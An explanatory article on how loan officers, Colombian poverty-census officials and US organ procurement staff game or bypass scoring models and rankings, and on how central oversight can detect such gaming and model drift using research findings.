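# How human operators game automated decision models, and how central oversight detects gaming and model drift

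## Scoring models, the people who use them and the people who oversee them

A scoring model is a statistical formula that turns recorded facts about a person or case into a number representing how likely some outcome is. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, transplant systems to rank patients, welfare agencies to select claims for checking, and child protection services to choose which reports to investigate. In all of these settings, people enter the data and act on the score, and what they do shapes the outcomes that statisticians use to build the next version. An employee can therefore steer a model toward bad decisions without touching its code. A model can also go wrong without anyone steering it, because the world has changed since it was fitted. Central overseers have to detect both problems and tell them apart, although the two can look much alike in the data.

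Consumer lending is a simple example that bank supervisors have documented in detail. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter with text from 2007, describes how lenders build a scorecard. It belongs to the credit-card manual for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator. The modeller starts with a sample of past applications, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applicants. The modeller then looks for characteristics that separate the good accounts from the bad, such as present debts, repayment record and time with the current employer. Each answer earns points, and the sum of the points is the score. The lender chooses a *cut-off* score, lends to applicants who score at or above it and refuses those who score below it.

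The *operator* is the employee or official who enters data into a model or acts on its output, such as a loan officer or a caseworker. The *subject* is the person or case the model scores. *Central oversight* is the team or body, separate from the operators, that monitors the model and its use across the organisation.

Most writing about people who "game" algorithms is about the people being scored, such as a loan applicant who learns what the bank rewards and adjusts accordingly. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who build or manage such models for the public sector in five countries. They list gaming by the staff who use the model as a separate problem that researchers on algorithms had largely neglected. The head of analytics at one tax agency told them that he withheld the model's risk indicators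 from the agency's own auditors, in case they based their investigations on the indicators instead of the model's output. Operators can learn which entries change the score more easily than applicants can, because a loan officer sees hundreds of decisions and an applicant sees only one.

### The path of one case

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month and employs 100 loan officers, who each handle 100. Its model sorts the applications into ten score bands of 1,000 each, from the riskiest in band one to the safest in band ten. The cut-off lies between bands four and five, so 4,000 applications fail and 6,000 pass. For simplicity, everyone who passes takes the loan. The lender expects 3% of these borrowers, or 180, to default. In band five, just above the cut-off, it expects 5% to default, or 50 out of 1,000. That leaves 130 expected defaults among the 5,000 borrowers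 in the safer bands, a rate of 2.6%. These figures are plausible. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) reports a default rate of 2.49% for consumer loans at a large European bank.

An applicant brings a payslip to the branch and mentions two existing debts, and the loan officer enters her details. The model computes her score only from what he typed, so he already influences it when he decides what to ask, which documents to look at and how to record anything doubtful, such as overtime pay that may not last.

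Her application falls in the fourth band and fails. The officer cannot change the formula or the cut-off, but on many systems he can change an entry and resubmit the application. Each submission is a *scoring trial*, and a single application may go through several.

Organisations differ in how much room they leave for human judgement once a model has produced a score. Some lenders treat the score as final. Others, the FDIC notes, have a person review applications that score within a set range around the cut-off. An *override* is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation or ranking, such as lending to an applicant who failed or turning down one who passed. European bank rules use the word more broadly, to include human judgement that replaces a rating's inputs as well as its output. The European Banking Authority (EBA) cites the provision that requires banks to document such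 cases and the staff responsible. When a model produces a ranking, an override means passing over the name at the top, as happens in organ allocation.

If the applicant gets her loan, the lender waits, often for a year or more, to see whether she repays. The officer has little control over repayment, but he helped decide whether the lender could observe it, since the 4,000 applicants who fail each month leave no repayment record with this lender. In other fields, the operator influences the outcome itself. Tax auditors decide which returns to investigate, and the fraud they find becomes the data for the next model. Veale and colleagues therefore describe them as both decision arbiter and data collector.

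Finally, the modellers refit the model on the accumulated records. Loan officers take no part in this step, but the data include every entry, resubmission and override from the earlier steps. Unless somebody has marked the false entries, the modellers will treat them as facts about borrowers.

### Gaming, correction, error and discretion

Suppose the officer lowers the applicant's recorded debts from €12,000 to €7,000, and she passes on the second trial. The log would hold the same two figures whatever the reason for the change. He may have corrected the record after she produced a letter showing that she had paid off one of the loans, or he may have misread such a letter. She may share a debt with a former husband, and a reasonable officer could count all of it or half. Or he may have picked a number so that she would pass.

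An operator is *gaming* a model when they use it to get a result they want at the expense of the model's purpose. This definition is adapted from the one that *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) gives for subjects. The paper counts strategic behaviour as gaming only if it is undesirable and brings people favourable decisions they do not merit. Using knowledge of the algorithm to become a better candidate, or to escape an unjustified refusal, is not gaming under that definition.

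That last exclusion is harder to apply to operators. An officer may be rightly convinced that an applicant will repay, and understate her debts because the model would otherwise reject her. The lender gains a good customer but also a false record, and its next model will be based partly on the false claim that a person with €7,000 of debt behaved as she did. If the officer had openly overridden the score and given a reason, the lender would have had the customer and a true record. On balance, the false entry counts as gaming even when the officer's judgement is sound, although the case for calling it gaming is weaker if the lender allows no overrides, because the officer then has no honest way to act on what he knows.

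Openly overriding a score can be valuable. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial in US child protection, where social workers were shown an algorithm's risk score as a decision aid and knew exactly which information it left out. The score reduced the workers' tendency to investigate Black children, particularly those with low scores. The workers also decided against some investigations of Hispanic children that the algorithm alone would have triggered. A team that treated every disagreement with the score as suspect would have lost that second effect. In lending, frequent overrides also suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's own policy, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process*.

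### The conflict of interest

An operator has reason to game a model when he controls something the model relies on, gains from a particular output and does not bear the later loss. For example, a loan officer enters an applicant's debts. If the lender pays him for each loan he makes, he gains when the application passes, and the lender bears the loss if the loan later fails. Officers at the bank that Berg and colleagues studied had similar incentives. Their bonus rose with the volume of loans and did not depend on defaults, and another unit took over each loan once they had made it.

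The problem shrinks if any one of these conditions is missing. An officer whose pay falls when his loans default has a reason to keep bad borrowers out. An officer who cannot alter the inputs cannot change the score, even if he wants to. The gain need not be money. A caseworker may want to clear a backlog, and a transplant doctor may want an organ for her patient. The doctor means well, but gaming the model to get the organ harms a patient at another hospital.

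Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, but has interests of its own. European law recognises this problem. Under Article 173 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), which sets capital rules for banks, a party that does not directly benefit from the decision to lend must complete or approve the risk ratings of companies, banks and governments. For retail loans, the article requires a review at least once a year, partly on a sample, but does not specify who assigns the initial rating, probably because having a second person check each of 10,000 small applications a month would be expensive. The safeguard therefore does not cover the kind of lending in which one officer most often handles a case alone.

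### Two kinds of drift

*Drift* is a change after deployment that makes a model fit reality less well, or that warns it may. A little notation makes it precise. Let x stand for the recorded data on a case and y for its outcome, here default or repayment. Then p(x) is the distribution of the inputs, or how common each combination of data is among applicants. The expression p(y|x), "the probability of y given x", is the relationship between inputs and outcome: among applicants with the same data, the share who default. Together they fix the joint distribution of data and outcomes:

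p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the technical literature, counts any change in this joint distribution over time as drift. The change must be in one or both of the distribution's two factors. A change in p(x) is *input drift*, and a change in p(y|x) is *relationship drift*. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022) calls input drift "virtual drift" or "covariate shift" and relationship drift "real concept drift", while the review calls both "concept drift".

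As an example of input drift, suppose the lender opens a branch beside a university. Many more young people with short work histories apply, so more applicants fall into the lower score bands. Applicants with a given record still repay at the same rate as before, so the model may remain accurate, although its estimates will be rough if the original sample contained few students. As an example of relationship drift, suppose the largest employer in a town closes. Applicants from the town still report ten years in the same job and modest debts, as they did last year, but more of them now default.

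The overall default rate cannot show which of the two has occurred. If the invented lender's rate rises from 3% to 3.2%, every band may have become slightly riskier, or the fifth band may have grown from a sixth of all loans to a quarter while the risk within each band stayed the same.

Gaming can produce both kinds of drift at once. Suppose officers understate the debts of 200 applicants a month who belong in the fourth band, so that the fifth band holds 1,200 applications and the fourth only 800. The recorded p(x) has moved, although the applicants are the same. If 8% of the 200 default, the fifth band now produces 50 + 16 = 66 defaults among 1,200 loans, or 5.5% where the model predicts 5%. So p(y|x) has also moved, even though nobody's ability to repay has changed. Both movements arise because x is the recorded debt, which no longer matches the real debt. The damage is hard to see across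 the whole portfolio, because the model would predict 190 defaults among 6,200 loans and the lender would have 196, while chance alone typically moves a monthly total of that size by 13 or 14 in either direction.

A change in incentives can also cause relationship drift, even when every entry is true. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied US subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006, when lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors. A lender that keeps a loan has reason to learn things that no form records, such as whether the borrower's job is secure. They call this soft information, meaning that an outsider cannot easily verify it. A lender that sells the loan gets no reward for collecting it, because the buyer pays only for what the buyer can check. Lenders then approve borrowers with sound paperwork but poor prospects, whom they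 would once have turned away. Rajan said in the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* that hard information "can mean something very different across these two worlds", referring to the periods before and after the change.

The data fit this account. A default model estimated on loans from 1997–2000 predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 onward, and the shortfall grew as lenders sold more of their loans. It was largest where soft information should matter most, among borrowers with low credit scores and loans that were large relative to the value of the house. Falling house prices could also explain the shortfall, at least for loans made in 2005 and 2006. About half of the error remained when the model was re-estimated on a moving window of recent loans and house prices were taken into account. That is a good reason to take the incentive effect seriously, but the economy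 may account for much of what looks like a failure of incentives.

### What the centre can see

One loan officer at the invented lender handles about ten fifth-band applications a month and should expect one default among them every two months. That is too few defaults for him or his branch manager to tell whether the band's default rate is 5% or 5.5%. The central team has 1,000 such applications a month, or 12,000 a year, and can compare each officer with the other 99. It can also follow a loan after it leaves the branch and connect a default with the entries someone made two years earlier, if the lender has kept them.

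The central team does not meet the applicant. It has the figure for her debts and perhaps the earlier figure too, but it did not see the letter she put on the desk or hear about the former husband. It can ask for documents in a sample of cases, but these cannot show whether an officer was right to trust someone. That is soft information in the sense of Rajan and colleagues, and it stays with the person who met the applicant. The centre also does not always know how its data were produced. Veale and colleagues point out that public bodies collect most of their data for everyday administration, and that staff can change what they record without the people responsible for a model hearing of it. The staff may not know that the model exists.

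## Changing the data until the score passes

A lender that distrusts its loan officers' judgement can instead base every decision on a score calculated from hard information, meaning facts that someone else could in principle check, such as income and debts. Economists have seen this as one answer to the conflict of interest inside a bank. In a model of loan origination by the economist Inderst, a bank's choice of credit scoring depends partly on the difficulty of managing its own loan officers. However, the officers still enter the information, and the score will be wrong if they enter false information.

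### A bank that allowed no overrides

The European bank that Berg and colleagues studied relied on hard information alone. Between May 2008 and June 2010, 5,634 officers in more than 1,000 branches handled 242,011 consumer loan applications, of which 116,969 became loans. Each application received a rating from 1, the safest, to 24, the riskiest. The rating combined five scores. One came from an outside credit bureau, and three were based respectively on personal details such as age, the customer's account and any existing loan. The fifth, the financial score, combined income, costs, assets and liabilities.

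If the rating was worse than the cut-off, the system rejected the application. The officer could not override the rejection or add information about the applicant that the form had no field for. He could only drop the application, or change the data and ask for a new rating. Officers ran 442,255 scoring trials, an average of 1.83 per application. At least half of the applications had only one trial, and one had 69.

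Only the last trial entered the bank's official records. A separate risk-management system kept every trial, but officers generally did not know this, and the risk managers had rarely used it. For each loan that went ahead, the officer had to file documents such as a salary certificate. The bank later checked a random sample of these files instead of checking each loan before granting it.

The officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary. Their fee for each completed loan was about 20 times what they gained by improving a rating by one notch, so getting an application over the cut-off mattered far more to them than improving one that had already passed. The bank also ranked the officers against each other at least weekly.

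### What happened when the cut-off moved

On 1 January 2009 the bank's managers, worried about the economy, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11. Applicants rated 12, 13 or 14 no longer qualified for a loan. The managers left the rating formula and the officers' sales targets unchanged, so officers had to make as many loans as before from a smaller pool of applicants.

Officers shifted their extra trials when the cut-off changed. Applications first rated 12 averaged 1.93 trials before the change and 2.76 after it. The average also rose from about 2.0 to 2.7 for those first rated 13, and from about 2.1 to 2.6 for those first rated 14. Applications first rated 1 to 11 passed under both rules, and their averages hardly changed. Those first rated 15 went from one notch short of a loan to four, and their average fell from 3.23 trials to 2.73. Typing errors cannot explain this pattern, because officers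 had no reason to start making more of them in January 2009 on applications rated 12 to 14 and fewer on those rated 15.

An honest officer may recheck a failed application, which probably accounts for some of the extra trials. After the change, even applications rated 24, which had almost no chance of being raised to a pass, went through about 2.4 trials, compared with about 1.5 for those with the best ratings. When Berg and colleagues controlled for the rating and for the characteristics of the customer, the loan and the officer, applications that failed at first still went through roughly 30% more trials than those that passed. The number of trials shows that officers responded to rejections, but not whether the figures they entered were true.

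About 35,000 applications failed on their first trial. Roughly 16% of them, or about 5,600, had passed by the last trial, some presumably after honest corrections. Only 0.4% of the applications that passed at first ended below the cut-off. Almost all of the improvement came from the financial score, while the other four scores barely changed. One would expect this from manipulation, since an officer can change a debt figure more easily than a credit bureau's report. It would also fit honest correction, because officers' typing errors occur in the fields they fill in themselves.

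### Thirteen minutes on 4 May 2009

In one application from the bank's records, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000. At 4:03 p.m. the officer entered a monthly income of €1,900, monthly costs of €1,080, assets of €1,800 and liabilities of €23,000. The rating was 12, one notch short of passing.

Eleven minutes later the officer raised the income to €1,950, and the rating stayed at 12. About half a minute later he cut the liabilities to €10,000, and the rating improved to 11. The customer now qualified for the loan, but the officer manually rejected the application and entered liabilities of €19,000. The rating went back to 12. At 4:16 he changed the liabilities back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

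Berg and colleagues conclude that the final figure was clearly not a correction. If the officer had just learned that the debts were €10,000, he would have had no reason to try €19,000 half a minute later, and if he had learned that they were €19,000, he would have kept that figure. He could have been unsure whether to count a debt of €9,000, but even then he settled the doubt in favour of the figure that passed. The bank's official records held only the last trial, with debts of €10,000 and a rating of 11, and nothing in that entry looks unusual.

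### Testing correction against manipulation

To find out how common the practice was, Berg and colleagues looked at how often the loans defaulted. If officers use extra trials to correct mistakes, the final data are accurate, and a loan that reaches a rating of 11 after four trials should default about as often as one that received 11 on the first trial. If they use the trials to manipulate the data, the final rating is better than the borrower deserves, and the loan should default more often.

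Across all ratings, loans with more than two trials defaulted more often within 12 months than loans with one or two. The rates were 3.33% against 2.16% before the cut-off changed, and 3.67% against 2.28% after. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because loans with many trials also tend to have worse ratings. Comparing loans with the same final rating provides stronger evidence.

| Final rating | Period | One or two trials | More than two trials | Difference (points) |
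|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Before January 2009 | 5.20% | 5.69% | 0.49 |
| 13 | Before January 2009 | 7.76% | 6.35% | −1.41 |
| 14 (cut-off) | Before January 2009 | 7.09% | 12.15% | 5.06 |
| 9 | From January 2009 | 2.77% | 2.60% | −0.17 |
| 10 | From January 2009 | 3.91% | 4.31% | 0.40 |
| 11 (cut-off) | From January 2009 | 7.83% | 10.11% | 2.28 |

The gap is large only at the cut-off, where an extra trial can turn a rejection into a loan. At every other rating, in both periods, it is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Before January 2009, a rating of 11 passed comfortably, and the gap there was about one point. Once 11 became the worst rating that still passed, the gap doubled and became statistically significant.

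This pattern also counts against the idea that officers run more trials on complicated cases, which are riskier anyway. Complicated cases also exist at a rating of 9, where the extra trials made no difference. Officers looking for mistakes only when an application failed would not explain the pattern either. The loans they rescued would then have more accurate data than loans that passed at once, which nobody had rechecked, so they should default no more often.

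A harder objection is that each rating covers a range of risk. An application that starts at 12 and improves to 11 is probably near the risky end of the range for 11, so the loan would default somewhat more often than the average loan rated 11 even if every figure were true. This can hardly explain a five-point gap at 14, because among loans with few trials in that period, the default rate differed by only about two points between ratings 11 and 14. It could explain more of the 2.28-point gap at 11 after the change, since the default rate there was about four points higher than at 10.

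Another of the study's tests helps answer the objection that the later trials added true information. If they did, the improvement in the rating between the first and last trials should help predict default. Berg and colleagues report that the initial rating predicted default but the improvement did not, although they do not print the estimates. The officers' first entries were therefore more informative. The initial ratings also had no unusual excess on the passing side of the cut-off, which suggests that the manipulation began after the first rejection.

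The time between trials also suggests that some officers were changing the data to get a passing score. An officer who waits for a document needs hours or days between trials, while one who tries out figures needs a minute. Among loans with more than one trial, those with shorter gaps between trials defaulted more often. By the study's estimate, the default rate would be about 0.6 percentage points higher for loans with trials a minute apart than for loans with trials a day apart, other things equal.

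Loans also defaulted more often when officers had reduced the recorded liabilities or costs. A 10% cut in recorded monthly costs was associated with a default rate about 0.24 percentage points higher, and halving the recorded liabilities with a rate about 0.14 points higher. Increases in assets and income had no clear effect, though the estimate for income is too imprecise to rule one out. Berg and colleagues attribute the difference to paperwork, because an officer needs a document to support added income but can understate debts by leaving one out.

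With all controls included, an increase from one trial to 2.63 was associated with a default rate 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher, which is 12–16% of the bank's average. This may understate the damage, because an officer who knows the system well can reach the cut-off on the second trial, and the comparison then counts that loan among those with few trials.

These results describe groups of loans, so they cannot prove that an officer manipulated any particular one. Even at the cut-off, about 90% of the loans with more than two trials did not default within the year. An overseer who treated every such loan as manipulated would accuse many officers who had only corrected a mistake.

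Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, the journal version of the study, estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity, which is profit as a share of shareholders' capital, by 1.5 percentage points. For a bank with €1 billion of equity, that would be €15 million a year. The 2013 working paper, the source of the trial counts and default rates, measured the damage only in defaults. But this bank also set its interest rates by the rating, so it could lose money on a manipulated loan both by lending to someone it had meant to refuse and by charging an interest rate meant for a safer borrower.

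The two versions also differ on which officers manipulated most. In the working paper, officers who had completed few of their applications in the previous three months ran more trials. That link disappeared when the analysis compared each officer's behavior at different times, so it may have reflected lasting differences between officers rather than a reaction to a few poor months. The 2020 version reports that manipulation was widespread and that low performers manipulated more toward the end of the year. An annual bonus would give them a reason to do so.

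### The operator's choice

An operator who is tempted to enter a false figure has something to gain and something to lose. Let g be the value of a pass to him, and a the amount by which the false figure raises the chance of a pass. Let e be the effort it takes, including any discomfort he feels about lying, d the chance that someone detects it, and f the penalty if they do. Gaming pays when

g · a > e + d · f

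Suppose that an officer at the invented lender with 100 loan officers earns €60 for each completed loan and values the effort of changing an entry at €2. The lender discovers one in 100 false debt figures, and an officer who is caught loses €2,000 in bonus. The right-hand side is then 2 + 0.01 × 2,000, or €22.

For an applicant just below the cut-off, a modest cut in the recorded debts might raise the chance of a pass from zero to 60%. The officer's expected gain is then €36, so the false entry pays. For an applicant in the riskiest band, the same cut might raise the chance to only 5%, which is worth €3. If an application has already passed, the officer can gain only from a better rating. At the European bank, an extra notch was worth about a twentieth of the fee, which here would also be €3. Gaming is therefore concentrated just below the cut-off, even if every officer is equally willing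 to lie about every applicant. At the European bank, the average rating improved by 0.63 notches between the first and last trials for applications that failed the first trial, but by only 0.02 notches for those that passed it.

The inequality also explains which field the officer falsifies. If he overstated the applicant's income, the figure would have to match a payslip. If the lender discovers one in 20 false income figures, the expected penalty is €100, which is more than the whole fee, so the officer would expect to lose money by falsifying income for any applicant.

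Other findings from the bank fit this reasoning. Officers earned larger fees on larger loans, and they ran about 12% more trials for a loan of roughly €20,700 than for one of €10,000. They ran slightly fewer trials for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account records that officers could not change. When managers tightened the cut-off but kept the targets, each remaining pass became more valuable to an officer short of his target.

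People also have no reason to falsify a field unless it affects the score. Gamba and Hennesy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, analyse a lender whose model uses an input that people can alter at a cost. The coefficients the lender would estimate from later data shift down if the unaltered input is related to default, and stay stable if it is not. People therefore have reason to falsify the inputs that help the lender predict risk.

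An operator acts on the chance of detection he perceives, which may differ from the real one. Most of the officers at the European bank did not know that a system kept their discarded trials, so the log could not have deterred them. Checks that officers do know about can have side effects. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* that internal controls at a bank lending to small businesses prompted its officers to inflate the ratings they proposed. One likely reason is that an officer proposes a higher rating when he expects a colleague to mark it down. The inequality treats a check only as a deterrent, which is too simple when the operator can adjust to the checker.

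### Colombia's poverty score

In Colombia, local politicians could gain votes rather than bonus money. In the early 1990s the government began a Census of the Poor (SISBEN, its Spanish abbreviation) to decide who should receive social benefits. Municipal staff went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods, and a formula turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, education, work and income into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. In urban areas, a score of 47 or less qualified a family for subsidised health insurance and, after 2002, for a wider range of programmes.

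The national government supplied the questionnaire and the computer program that calculated the score, while each municipality scheduled the interviews and processed the answers. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003 and found that local behaviour changed partway through that period.

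At first, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify for benefits. In those years, interviews increased around mayoral elections, most noticeably before the 1997 election. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since the interviews were real and a poor family could benefit from one.

Sometime after July 1997, municipal officials received the formula in a presentation that also circulated as a pamphlet. In 1998 a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the cut-off of 47, with many families at or just below it and far fewer just above. In earlier years, any break was too small to distinguish from zero. The break grew through 2003, while the surges in interviews before elections disappeared.

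A worsening economy could have made more families poor, but it would not have bunched their scores on one side of the eligibility cutoff of 47. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose answers could not qualify anyone for benefits, show a smooth distribution of scores around that cutoff. The municipalities also had not simply become better at finding the poor, since the numbers of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant.

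Camacho and Conover reran the formula on the recorded answers to see how the scores had changed. The results mostly matched the recorded scores and had the same break at 47, so most of the manipulation must have been in the answers, not in the calculation. The manipulation was cruder in four municipalities in one state, which recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not produce, all below the cut-off.

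Camacho and Conover looked for families with nearly identical answers in the same municipality and month to get some idea of how many scores were false, which the break at 47 does not show directly. They flagged records where an unusually high share of families matched. These records covered about 415,000 people, or 2.3% of the urban residents in the data. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of those in the 1993 household survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. The method would miss a family with one altered answer and may have flagged some families that really resembled their neighbours, so the figure is a rough guide to one form of manipulation. The total could be higher.

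### What elections had to do with it

Camacho and Conover explain the switch from interviews to false scores with a model of a mayor who wants to win votes. The mayor chooses n, the share of interviews to hold before the election, and k, the share of people above the cut-off whose scores to lower. Both cost more the more the mayor does. The best choices are

n = ψφRbF / η

k = ψφRb(1 − F) / c

Here R is the reward for winning, b is the benefit to a voter, and F is the share of people at or below the cut-off, who can gain from an interview. The rest, 1 − F, can gain only from a false score. φ and ψ measure how strongly a small benefit to voters affects the mayor's chance of winning, and ψ is larger when the election is closer. η is the cost of extra interviews, and c is the cost of false scores, including the risk of exposure.

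The operator's inequality gives a yes-or-no answer for one case, and these equations give the amount of cheating across a whole town, but the reasoning is the same. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

k / n = (η / c) · (1 − F) / F

Once officials had the formula, they could tell which answers would bring a family's score under 47, so scores became easier to falsify. This lowered c in the model, and cheating rose relative to interviewing. The model also predicts more cheating where elections are close and less where exposure would be very damaging.

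To test the first of these predictions, Camacho and Conover measured the gap between the share of interviews scoring just below the cut-off of 47 and the share scoring just above it, in the six months before the elections of 1997, 2000 and 2003. They measured competition by the winner's margin in the previous election, because manipulation might affect the margin in the current one. When competition was one standard deviation higher, equivalent to a winning margin about 18 percentage points smaller, the gap was 0.18 standard deviations larger, a modest effect. The estimate is based on changes within the same municipality over time, so permanent differences between towns cannot explain it.

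There is weaker evidence that the risk of exposure discouraged cheating. The gap at 47 tended to be smaller in municipalities with more community organisations and higher newspaper circulation, where cheating may have been riskier. But these municipalities could differ from others in many ways, and Camacho and Conover call the evidence suggestive.

### Who changed the answers

At the European bank, officers typed in the figures, so the records link each change to the officer who made it. Some applicants may have suggested a lower debt figure or lied about what they owed, and the log doesn't record whose idea each change was. But the number of trials jumped after the cut-off moved, which suggests that the officers' own incentives played a large part.

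In Colombia, many more people could have been responsible. A family could hide its possessions, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of households that borrowed and lent children. An interviewer or a data-entry clerk could record a different answer from the one the family gave, and an official could tell either of them to do so.

Some records suggest organised manipulation. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. These people lived in different neighbourhoods, but their records had the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person. Neighbours copying from each other could not have produced this, and the supervisors would probably have noticed interviewers selling answers on that scale.

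Most of the suspicious scores have no such trail. The link with close elections suggests that politicians were involved, and newspapers at the time reported that politicians offered interviews in exchange for votes. Mayors could not run for a second consecutive term, but they may still have wanted to help their party or a preferred successor, or to run for another office later. This evidence doesn't show whether anyone in a particular town gave an instruction, or who it was.

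The Colombian data also lack the two things that made the test at the bank possible. Municipalities generally interviewed each household only once, so there is usually no earlier answer to compare with the final one. And if a family with a true score of 50 was recorded at 46, it received health insurance, and no later event, like a default at the bank, would show that the score was wrong.

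## Overriding the recommendation or passing over the ranking

Accurate data and a sound formula achieve little if staff can ignore the ranking they produce. Loan officers at the European bank could not override the score, so they changed the data instead. In the US organ transplant system, staff place donated organs using a computerised ranking of patients, but they can skip patients on the list. In 2024 they did so for nearly one organ in five.

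### How the ranking works

More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ. About 55 nonprofit *organ procurement organisations* work under government contracts to find donors, recover their organs and distribute them. When an organ becomes available, an algorithm picks out the patients whose blood type, height and weight suit it, and ranks them in a list called the *match run*. *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, explains that patients rank higher if they are sicker, have waited longer or are nearby. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), whose members include the procurement organisations and the transplant hospitals, sets the ranking rules. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network.

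Procurement staff are supposed to follow the order of the match run. They offer the organ to the first patient's hospital, and if it declines, they offer it to the second patient's hospital. A refusal does not break the sequence, because the first patient's doctors had the chance to accept.

If staff skip a patient without making an offer, they enter a *bypass code*, a number that records the reason. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* lists five codes that identify allocation out of sequence. One is for operational reasons at the procurement organisation, one is for medical urgency on the donor's side, and two are for expedited placement, an attempt to place the organ faster than the normal order allows. The fifth is "other", with a space for an explanation.

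Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, counted these codes in kidney match runs from 2020 to 2024. An expedited-placement code appeared on 13.8 million offers, about 91% of those the study classed as out of sequence. A donor-urgency code appeared on only 3,675. The totals are large because staff can skip thousands of patients for a single kidney. The counts are little evidence of motive, since "expedited placement" describes what staff did without giving their reason.

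In an expedited placement, staff choose a hospital they expect to accept the organ, and the hospital can then give it to any of its patients. The New York Times found that some hospitals kept "hot lists" of preferred candidates for these placements. In the spring of 2024, a kidney became available that was a perfect match for Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old who had been on the waiting list for nearly a decade. He was first on the match run, but the kidney went to a man 3,557 places below him.

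### Counting the bypasses

Allocation out of sequence rose from about 1% in 2019 to about 18% in 2024, according to *AOOS Workgroup Update* (Wilkerson, 2025), a letter from the chair of the network's working group on the problem. Other figures for 2024 are slightly higher. *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* (Becker's Hospital Review) gives 19% of transplants from deceased donors, and *Conducting data-driven oversight to improve efficiency and fairness in the organ transplant* (U.S. Digital Corps) gives more than 9,000 organs, or nearly 20%.

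Different counting rules probably explain part of the gap. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* counts allocation events, and one event can place several organs, such as a kidney and a pancreas for the same patient, so counting organs can give a different percentage. Analysts also have to decide whether to include cases coded as "other". Yu and colleagues included them only if the explanation contained a term such as "expedited" or "open offer".

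The starting point is also uncertain. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) reports 2.2% for 2018, twice Wilkerson's figure for 2019. But even an increase from 2.2% to 18% is far too large for a difference in counting to explain.

### The case for skipping patients

Procurement organisations and their supporters argue that skipping patients saves organs. A kidney deteriorates while it is stored on ice, and some hospitals rarely accept one from an older or sicker donor. If staff call each of these hospitals in turn, the kidney may become unusable before they reach one that wants it. Rule changes in 2021 also complicated placement, and regulators now judge the organisations partly by how many of the organs they recover are transplanted.

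If the argument is right in a particular case, and the organ would otherwise go unused, the bypass isn't gaming, because the ranking is meant to get organs to patients fairly. It is gaming if staff skip patients because one call is quicker than thirty, or because they favour a hospital, since that gets staff a result they want but undermines the ranking's purpose. Staff could enter the same code for both kinds of bypass.

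A procurement organisation that bypasses the ranking can break the rules even if its only aim is to save a kidney. A federal regulation lets a transplant hospital give an organ to another suitable patient if the organ would otherwise be wasted, for example because the intended recipient turns out to be too ill for surgery. But the health department has advised the network that this provision does not allow procurement organisations to make offers out of sequence. HRSA's *Staying Compliant* adds that no exceptions for expedited placement are currently in force.

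HRSA disputes that bypassing saves organs, because the share of recovered organs that nobody transplants has risen along with allocation out of sequence, and organisations with more bypasses also tend to have more unused organs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an organisation that recovers many kidneys from older donors will have more trouble placing them, so it may have more bypasses and more unused kidneys even if every bypass helps. He et al. list the growing recovery of such kidneys among the likely causes of the rise.

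### Two kidneys from one donor

Yu and colleagues held donor quality constant by comparing kidneys from the same donor, since most deceased donors provide two. If staff skip patients because a donor's kidneys are hard to place, they should have trouble placing both. The study identified 4,313 donors with one kidney allocated in the normal order and the other out of sequence.

The kidney placed in order went to a patient at a median of ninth place on the match run, while the other went to a patient at a median of 462nd place. Staff also abandoned the normal order sooner over time. In 2020, the first bypass code for these kidneys appeared at a median of 393rd place. By 2024, it appeared at 28th place, after offers to about ten hospitals. Transplant specialists commonly call a kidney hard to place once it has passed about 100 patients.

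In 2024, only 14.8% of the second kidneys went to the hospital that had just accepted the first, where one would expect staff to offer them if speed was the aim. Over the whole period, the kidneys placed out of sequence travelled further, at a median of 164 nautical miles against 122, and spent longer on ice, at 24.1 hours against 19.4.

Among patients already on dialysis, those who received a kidney out of sequence had spent a median of 2.7 years on it, compared with 4.7 years for those who received the other kidney in order. More of the out-of-sequence recipients also had private insurance (29% against 23%) and university degrees (30% against 26%). Patient and kidney survival did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the hospitals' freedom to choose a recipient brought no measurable medical benefit.

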